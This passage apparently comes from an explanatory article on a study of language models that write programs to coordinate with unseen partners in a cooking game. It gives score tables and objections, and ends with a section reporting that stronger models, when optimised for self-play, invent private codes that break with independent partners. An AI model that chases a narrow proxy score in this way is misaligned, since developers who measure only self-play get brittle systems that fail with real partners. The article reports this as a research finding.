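| Network trained by self-play | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

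The programs cooperate about twice as well with unseen partners as the networks do, and memorised solutions cannot explain this difference. In Block Grid, the networks are better with their training partners.

Another objection is that all these models learned from much the same text, so they may share ideas about what is natural, such as which cook should fetch the plates, even in a kitchen that nobody has described before. Tests in new kitchens and with pairs of models from different companies don't rule this out. Shared ideas of this kind would not be available in the label-free version of zero-shot coordination that Treutlein and colleagues defined. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared ideas may help, and reply that people also rely on a shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers.

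If the intended partners are people, it matters whether people share the models' common ground. The best evidence so far is Claude Fable 5.1's score of 19.34 with bots trained on human games, achieved without any written conventions. But no people played with the programs or the hybrids, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans.

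### When stronger models make worse partners

In a final experiment in the six original kitchens, Chirra and colleagues changed only the goal. They told the models to maximise the self-play score and kept whichever program scored highest with itself. Stronger models got higher self-play scores, but their programs' scores also dropped more when paired with a program from another run.

One author writes the program for both cooks and can give them a private code, for example to avoid losing points by pressing the recipe button. A stronger model can find more elaborate codes that save more time or points, but two authors are less likely to choose the same one. Independent authors choosing at random agree half the time when two signals stand for two messages, but only once in 24 times when four signals stand for four messages, because there are 24 possible codes. A weaker model that never finds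 such a code has a smaller advantage to lose when its program is paired with a stranger's.

When the goal was to work well with independently written partners, stronger models had higher cross-play scores. But if a developer judges programs only by how well they work with copies of themselves, switching to a stronger model may produce a program that works less well with unfamiliar partners.
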